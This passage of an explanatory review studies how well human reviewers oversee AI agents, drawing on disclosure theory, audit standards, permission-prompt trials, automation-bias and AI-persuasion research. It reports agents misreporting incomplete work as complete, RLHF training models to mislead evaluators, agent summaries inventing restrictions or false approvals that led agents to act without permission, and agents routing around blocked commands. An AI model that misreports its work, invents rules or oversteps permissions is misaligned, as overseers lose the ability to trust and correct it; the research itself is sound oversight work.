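Two papers from 1981 reach a much more hopeful answer by assuming that the interested party can be vague or silent but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best to reveal the number.

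Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything relevant.

The shop could try to create these conditions by listing the failures that matter, including a late answer from the bank, and telling engineers to treat any item without a checkable result as a failure. An agent whose change handles late answers correctly would then have a reason to attach the proof, because engineers would refuse the change if the result were missing, just as they would if it showed a failure.

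This only works if the engineer can check the claims easily. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Safe to release" is more like the doctor's claim. For qualities that are hard to verify, he suggests a warranty on something easier to observe. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can see when it breaks down. An agent has no money to pay a refund, so a warranty against double charges would have to come from the company that sells it.

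Milgrom's result also assumes that the buyer knows what the seller knows and can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." This assumption is hard to meet with coding agents, since those studied by Smyth and colleagues rarely admitted that a review was incomplete.

Silence is harder to interpret if the agent may not have run the test. Suppose it tests only half of the 1,100 changes for late answers, reports the 495 passes, and says nothing about the 55 failures or the 550 untested changes. The engineer has no result for 605 changes, of which 82% are safe. An engineer who demands 99% confidence rejects all 605, including 495 safe ones. If a deadline leads the engineer to accept 80%, the engineer approves all 605, including the 55 in which the agent found a fault.

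Milgrom also shows that when a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's observations, the salesman may report just the most favourable ones. If an agent has 200 log entries and the engineer has time to read ten, the engineer should expect to see the ten most favourable to the agent. A rival with the opposite interest could point out the entries left out, which is part of the idea behind debate between AI systems.

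People are also less suspicious of missing information than the theory requires. In the experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Code reviewers get little such feedback, so the trusting engineer seems a better starting assumption for everyday code review than the one who reasons perfectly.

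### How auditors handle a company's own evidence

Financial auditors regularly work with evidence from an interested party, because the company they audit prepares its own accounts, supplies many of the records behind them, and wants them approved. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Several requirements in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, have close equivalents in the payment case.

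| Rule for auditors | Equivalent for the engineer |
| --- | --- |
| More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality | Another 400 tests against the agent's simulated bank don't fix the simulation |
| A knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than internal sources alone | Prefer the bank's record of charges to the agent's log extract |
| Test the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information, or the controls over them | Compare the extract with the full log, including what the agent left out |
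| Questions to company staff aren't enough on their own | Don't rely on the agent's answer when asking whether it tested late answers |
| Investigate when sources conflict | If the bank shows two charges and the agent's log shows one, find out why before approving |

A newer paragraph of the standard covers electronic information, such as shipping documents, that a company received from an outside source and then gave to the auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must test either whether the company changed it or the controls meant to prevent changes. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). By the same reasoning, an engineer should read the bank's documentation on the bank's site instead of relying on a passage that the agent pasted into the pull request.

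The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) requires auditors to check a company's cash, and the money its customers owe, by confirming the amounts with an outside party who knows them or by looking directly at that party's records. If experience shows that this isn't feasible for customer debts, auditors can use other outside evidence, such as later payments, but must document why.

In a confirmation, the auditor chooses which items to check, sends the requests and receives the replies directly. If a reply goes to anyone else, the auditor has to ask for it again. The auditor also cannot use an intermediary if the company could override the intermediary's safeguards against tampering. An engineer would break the equivalent rule by reading the bank's responses on a monitoring page that the agent can edit.

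The wording of the request also affects how reliable the reply is. According to the standard, a blank form, which asks the other party to fill in the amount, may give more reliable evidence than one that states the amount and asks for agreement. However, fewer people reply to blank forms because they take more effort. For the payment change, the engineer could send a delayed test payment and ask the bank how many times it charged the card, rather than whether it agrees that it charged the card once.

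An auditor's *negative confirmation* request asks the other party to reply only if they disagree, so no reply may just mean that nobody read it. The PCAOB doesn't allow auditors to rely on these requests alone. A company that releases a change unless somebody objects is making the mistake of treating silence as sufficient evidence.

*Reperformance* means that the auditor independently repeats a procedure the company's staff performed. The equivalent for an engineer is to rerun the agent's tests. This would expose an invented result but not a mistake in the simulated bank, so the engineer also needs something like a confirmation. Choosing new test cases would also help. Under AS 1105, auditors can't project results from specially selected items onto the rest of an account, and for the same reason 42 cases chosen by the agent are weak evidence about the cases it left out.

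Auditors don't always follow these rules. The PCAOB replaced its old confirmation standard partly because its inspectors kept finding problems and some auditors had failed to keep control of the confirmation process, according to the Federal Register (2023). The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is also revising its rules. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), open for comment until December 15, 2026, would strengthen the requirements for judging whether evidence is relevant and reliable. The IAASB aims to finish the revisions in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

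Auditors can also ask a bank how much money is in an account, and the bank usually knows. Many approvals of AI work lack such a source. If an agent proposes a new system design or draws a conclusion from research data, there may be no outside party who knows whether it is right, and the approver then has to go back to the original data or redo part of the work. AS 1105 ranks evidence without giving failure rates, so the shop couldn't learn its engineers' catch rate by following the standard.

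## Experiments on whether reviewers notice errors

An engineer can overlook a problem even when good evidence shows it. To measure how often, researchers insert known errors into the material reviewers check and count how many the reviewers stop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a trial on the permission prompts of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

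### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

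The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, which replaces most of the user's approvals with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%. By the earlier formula, the testers reduced the risk by a factor of 1.16 and the classifier reduced it by a factor of 9.1.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit probably explains much of the drop. But people who approve without reading also get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented late in sessions. The post doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing at random.

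These testers saw the command itself, and its danger was supposed to be obvious. The trial therefore measures attention but not whether people can resist a misleading account, which the engineer in the payment case would also have to do.

### What the testers would add to the automated check

A company could require approval from both the check and a person. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the check allowed.

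| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of those. Adding the testers to the check would have brought the total stopped to 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6% and the risk reduction factor from 9.1 to 9.6. If their catches were independent, the testers would have stopped 13.6% of the 116, or about 16 commands, for a joint catch rate of 90.5%.

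Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands the check caught and 5.2% of those it missed. If the 1,053 cases were separate, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred such trials. The testers never saw the check's verdict, so it can't have influenced them. More likely, some commands look harmless to both. But if the vendor used only a few different commands, the check's 116 misses might all come from two or three of them, and the evidence that testers and the check tend to miss the same commands would be weaker.

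After the check blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission, so the blocked command may still run. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the check blocked. Real users might be more careful with a command they know a classifier has blocked, but the trial didn't test that.

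The post also does not report how many ordinary commands the testers refused or the check blocked during the trial. Without those numbers, the 89% is hard to judge, as with the engineer who refuses everything.

### Would people take more care with their own systems?

The testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own code, and a person who notices a destructive command in a throwaway environment might reasonably let it run. So the 13.6% includes both people who missed the problem and people who saw it but didn't mind. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the danger was meant to be clear, and both should have helped them notice it.

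Having little at stake can't be the whole explanation, because people with equally little to lose did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually let through 96 of 238 such oversteps, stopping about 60%.

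Yan described each action in plain language, and the session took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, while Anthropic's trial had only one such prompt per session. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Excluding that action, participants stopped 68% of the overreaching actions.

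The difference in wording matters because a person can read a command carefully and still not know what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and attributes 31 of them to approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever is in the script. This problem probably explains less of Anthropic's result, since its commands were supposedly clear, but some testers may not have understood commands that a security engineer would.

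Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It sells Claude Code, built the classifier, commissioned the trial, and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. A low catch rate for people supports that decision. The main worry, though, is that a different trial design might have favoured people more. Developers working on their own projects know things that a classifier may not, such as that a folder with a dull name holds the only backup. When the danger of a command depends on such knowledge, they might catch many of the classifier's misses.

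Still, these approvals would deserve much credit only if the result were far off. If real stakes tripled the catch rate to 41%, sign-off would reduce the risk by a factor of only 1.7. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### People look less when a machine is looking

Psychologists studied the same problem in aviation long before AI agents existed. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment she and her colleagues published in 1999, in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

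The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Swain and Guttmann wanted this kind of data, a count of how often a second check fails when the first has failed. Students missed the events 3% of the time without the aid and 41% of the time when they had an aid that failed. In the THERP formula, that puts *a* at about 0.39, between moderate and high dependence. On these six events, a student's check would have reduced the risk by a factor of 33 without the aid and about 2.5 with it.

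The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. The aid seems to have changed where they looked more than what they believed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, similarly finds complacency when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An engineer who already knows that agents make mistakes may therefore still check less than they would without the agent's test report.

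The students did perform better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 without it. This is an improvement if every event matters equally, but not if the six events the aid misses are the ones that would cause a crash.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical experiments test people with much more training than Skitka's students. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

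| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the second group right. These figures somewhat overstate the damage from wrong advice because they compare it with right advice rather than no advice.

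Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from a language model's mistakes. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

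Physicians given sound ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of the errors because they include the three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the gap in top-diagnosis scores on the flawed ones was about 29 percentage points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted the ChatGPT recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

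*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how an AI system's advice changed physicians' answers. The 46 participants, who worked in dermatology, made 736 decisions. For each one, they answered without help, then saw the AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

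For a safety control, the important cases are those in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these 48 cases (64.6%). They kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the other 25. The groups are small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The engineer's task has the same form as the doctors', since both are given confident recommendations and have to find the ones that are wrong. But the doctors were diagnosing patients, not deciding whether to approve or stop an agent's work.

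### Rare errors are easier to miss

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. In the payment example, 4% of the agent's changes are harmful, and the double charge may occur once in several years. Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target in a picture, suggest that rarer errors are much harder to catch.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people doing a simulated baggage check missed four times as many targets when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports the same effect in experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped known cancers into the clinical work of mammogram specialists, who missed 30% of them. The specialists missed 12% of the same cancers in a session where cancers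 were common.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. Mitroff and Biggs used data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If code review works similarly, an engineer could have a high overall catch rate, mostly from familiar bugs, and still usually miss a rare fault that costs $1 million.

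People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, or because they need more convincing before they call something a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute the misses mainly to attention drifting from the task. In some experiments, people get used to pressing "no target" and press it too quickly.

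Code review differs from these tasks because the engineer doesn't know what the target looks like and has to reason about the code as well as look at it. The permission prompts in Anthropic's trial resemble the tasks more closely. A tester who had approved 50 harmless commands in a row had good reason to expect another harmless one, and about 95% of testers at that stage approved the dangerous command. Rewards may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* finds that people can prioritise targets with higher rewards, but that rarity affects their performance more than reward does.

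### Remedies that may not work

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers who stop paying attention should be asked for approval less often. Each request uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention, so an agent that asks about routine actions leaves less for the dangerous ones. Asking for more approvals can therefore make a system less safe.

The argument is plausible, but shorter sessions alone would not have helped Anthropic's testers much. If all of them had been as alert as those who met the dangerous command early, they would have stopped it about 17% of the time, reducing the number that got through by a factor of 1.2 compared with no review. Asking for approval less often should work better if it removes harmless requests, because dangerous ones would then make up a larger share of those reviewed.

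Yan partially tested this. In one group, a language model let through eight actions and sent only ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. These participants approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18 actions. So fewer requests didn't help, even though most of the remaining ones deserved a refusal. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and the experiment can't show what would happen if a developer's prompts fell from 200 a day to ten.

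The automated reviewer in that group had flagged every case of overreach, but a person made the final decision and let almost half go ahead. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could have blocked these actions, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 66.8% of the overreach they were then asked about. Setting rules in advance is therefore little use when the rule is to ask the person later. The results don't show that writing rules makes people careless, because they come only from people who had chosen to be asked.

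Another proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues did this and still abandoned a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before and after seeing AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

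The 7% can't be compared directly with the third, because it counts every assessment, including those where the advice was right or the pathologist was already wrong. Measured the same way, the physicians' rate was only 3%, since they turned 23 right answers into wrong ones in 736 decisions. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so neither shows how much it helps to decide before seeing it. Deciding first does at least give the company a record of what the engineer thought before the agent's summary could influence them.

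Breaks might also help, since Anthropic's testers got worse quickly and Dewis and colleagues attribute much of the problem to mind-wandering. But Anthropic didn't test breaks, and even rested testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands.

Skitka tried several other measures in a second experiment with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Adding a second person, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, and telling students beforehand that they must verify all made no difference to the number of errors. Students who had automation bias explained to them followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. The double charge in the payment example is more like those unannounced events.

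Attempts to help people find rare targets have had similar results. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, it didn't help to make people answer more slowly or to show them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet. Having two people search has produced mixed results.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of rarity disappeared when people were asked which item looked *most* like a target, instead of whether there was one. The effect came back as soon as they then had to decide whether that item really was a target. Similarly, an engineer asked to name the riskiest line in a change might find the right line and still approve the change.

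Companies can at least avoid making it harder to refuse than to approve. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelling data corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. This supports the University of Kent's warning about one-click approval.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airports have a remedy that also measures the catch rate. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

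Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L-like shapes, with a T on one screen in ten. Students found more of the Ts on the 250 ordinary screens when 50 screens with feedback were added. They found more whether the added screens came in one block, with a T on half of them, or were scattered through the task, with a T on every one. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

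According to a later experiment in the same paper, feedback wasn't the main reason students searched better. Planted targets seem to have helped by making targets appear more common. When students had to look for both T and O, the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted screens. A company that plants only crashes and typing mistakes may therefore make its engineers better at finding only those kinds of error.

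Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies for missed rare targets and found that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though these also increased false alarms. In the *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* experiment, inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image.

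Planted errors would still be useful just for measuring how often reviewers catch errors. Suppose the shop adds 100 harmful changes a year to the agent's 1,000. Engineers would then see 140 harmful changes among 1,100, or 12.7% instead of 4%. If they stopped 75 of the planted ones, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 65% and 83%. The shop would also know about every planted error they missed, whereas it may never learn of some real ones. Twenty-nine straight catches, enough to support a factor of 10, could take less than four months. Reaching 299 could take three years instead of seven and a half.

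The shop would need a reliable way to keep planted changes from reaching customers after someone approves them. Anthropic's trial did this for single commands by changing the text of the prompt but not the command that ran. For a pull request, the release system would have to block the change whatever the engineer decides.

The planted changes would also have to look like the agent's real work, or engineers could learn to recognise them and the measured catch rate would be too high.

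## Experiments in which AI writes the evidence

The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's trial saw the dangerous command itself, and most approved it, probably without paying much attention. An engineer who reads everything can still make the wrong decision if the agent wrote the evidence. Researchers study this by asking people to check an AI's work and giving them the AI's own account of it.

### Code that passes its tests

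*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the payment case. In the experiment, 36 programmers built six small Python features with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct for two features and visibly failed the supplied tests for two more. For the last two, it passed the tests but contained a hidden fault. The programmers had to get the tests to pass before handing in a feature, but they were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

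The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%), which reduces the risk by a factor of 1.7. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the features they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

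The kind of fault mattered even more. Programmers fixed 8% of the faults in one task and 75% in another, so the 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

The programmers fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first three features and 51% after seeing how those solutions had turned out, although practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a feature with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct feature came between the failure and the fault. Those 11 cases come from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Still, the shop's engineer sees 24 good changes for every harmful one, so the effect of a warning could fade well before the next harmful change.

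### A better display of the agent's work

For longer jobs, reviewers often get a *trace*, a record of the agent's steps with summaries along the way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

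In the first experiment, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts got it wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items added to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two.

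The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job. Participants recognised 65% of the wrong answers as wrong when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 39% when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps. This comparison is rough because the tasks weren't the same for each design. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The payment agent's process would look reasonable too, since it found a problem, wrote a fix and tested it.

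For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace and linked each item to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The averages in the paper also imply how many answers of each kind people got right:

| | Old display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
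| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

So the whole gain came from people refusing fewer right answers. As safety controls, both displays had a catch rate of 54% and cut the risk by a factor of about 2.2. People also became more confident in their misses, but the size of that increase is uncertain because there were only 11 misses per display.

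The way the researchers made the checklist probably explains much of this. They wrote it by hand from the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed it with a green tick. The new display made the agent's account easier to search but did not correct its mistakes. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the differences in results. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

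An explanation seems more useful when checking it is easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's decision. The explanation "I tested late answers" has the same problem if the engineer has to read 42 tests to confirm it. A link to the bank's own record of a delayed test charge would be much easier to check.

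### Recommendations with reasons

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how AI-written reasons affected evaluators' decisions in a real competition. The team, led from Harvard Business School, asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 entries to a global health challenge. The evaluators made some decisions without AI help. For others, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, either alone or with a written rationale.

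Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who saw a recommendation were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than evaluators who didn't. Adding a rationale had a smaller effect. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, software company Okoone's summary of the study, reports agreement of roughly 75% with or without a rationale, compared with 54% for unaided evaluators.

In an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), when the AI recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when the AI recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion or recommended passing it. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

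In the conference version, AI recommendations led to better decisions than no advice, with or without rationales, and adding rationales brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the newest version, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who saw rationales rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced, and the paper describes rationales as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

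This is weaker evidence against sign-offs than it first appears, because a coding agent argues for approval, and the rationales had no measurable extra effect when the AI recommended passing an entry. If the same pattern held in code review, an AI that wrote reasons for refusing changes would mostly lead reviewers to reject good ones. But "safe to release" is closer to a subjective criterion than an objective one, and expertise didn't protect the evaluators on subjective criteria.

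Explanations may also help trained people know when to doubt themselves. In a study of diagnosis described by DHInsights, explanations from a language model didn't make physicians significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did, but their confidence matched their accuracy better. With the new display for Magentic-UI, confidence matched accuracy less well.

### Permissions that nobody gave

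Agents sometimes write summaries for other copies of themselves. When a long job exceeds the amount of text a model can work with at once, the agent writes a summary, the system drops most of the history, and a new instance continues from the summary, often without any person reading it.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions* (Chu, 2026) tested whether such summaries invent rules. The agents worked on synthetic record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, and a separate ledger listed what they were allowed to do. In new tasks, 1.2% of one small model's summaries and 2.4% of another's stated a restriction that didn't exist. False approvals appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. These rates may be underestimates, because the AI readers that confirmed the cases saw only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

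In one case, a person named Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal. Chu restarted the next instance four times from that summary, and it renamed the folder twice. It never renamed the folder when neutral filler replaced the false sentence about the approval.

Across two sets of such cases, agents acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs with the original summary, 7 with the false approval removed, and none with the full history. Chu combined the two sets after seeing the results, and the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. Larger commercial models may behave differently. But even one such case matters for a sign-off, because the agent acted after the person had correctly refused.

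Adding the correct permissions to the summary didn't reliably stop agents from taking a forbidden action after Chu planted a false approval. They still took it in 42 of 142 runs, compared with 53 without the correction. It would be safer for the software that carries out the action to look up the approval in a record the agent can't write to.

Invented restrictions are less dangerous, but they use up reviewers' attention. Chu's agents often seemed to guess at them because their instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When a replacement sentence required approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. In an earlier set of tasks, the number of runs with needless approval requests fell from 278 to 112 of 1,920, while necessary requests stayed about the same.

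### When training rewards approval

No one instructed the agents in these experiments to mislead people. But training can teach a model to write misleading evidence if the reward depends on human approval, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

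"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of incorrect answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems.

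A loss of 18 points could lower the catch rate of an engineer at the shop from 60% to 42%, which would reduce the risk reduction factor from 2.5 to 1.7. The shop wouldn't see this in its approval figures, because it would also expect the approval rate to rise if the agent improved.

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models were released after that change, but in the file-review experiment they still falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. Of all their incomplete runs, 94% were misleading in some way. Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training caused this. They also found that more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

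In a report cited by Chu, OpenAI describes similar problems in summaries that models wrote during training. It flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's for containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI says better grading lowered the rate in later training.

The way people choose what to check can create the same bad incentive. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models reported over repeated rounds which factors had affected a result, and an auditor checked part of each report. Models reported less truthfully, and more often left out factors that mattered, when the choice of checks depended on the report than when it didn't. An engineer who tests only what an agent's summary claims is also letting the report determine the checks, so the agent can avoid a test by making no claim. Picking a few checks before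 opening the summary would help.

### What persuasion trials can add

Researchers have tested AI persuasion on far more voters and email users than on code reviewers. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked to an AI that argued for a candidate. The AI moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, it moved opposition voters about 10 points.

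In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the changes that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. This resembles Wen and colleagues' finding, though here the aim was openly to persuade.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a phishing trial with 101 participants split into four groups. In the trial, 54% of recipients clicked the link in AI-written emails, the same rate as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. These rates are imprecise because the groups were small.

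The voter results are weak evidence of an engineer's catch rate. They measure opinions about candidates and policies, which no test can settle, while the engineer can ask the bank how often it charged the card. The results are more relevant when a sign-off depends on how much risk to accept, because the engineer then has to weigh arguments too.

Clicking a link is more like answering a permission prompt. But people reading their email aren't looking for faults, so a reviewer should be harder to fool. On the other hand, an email from a stranger invites more suspicion than a report from a company's own agent, whose reports are usually right.

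Training may do little to close the gap. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,000 employees of an American hospital system for eight months and found that trained employees failed simulated phishing tests only 1.7% less often than untrained ones. Professional experience doesn't fully protect people either. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it.

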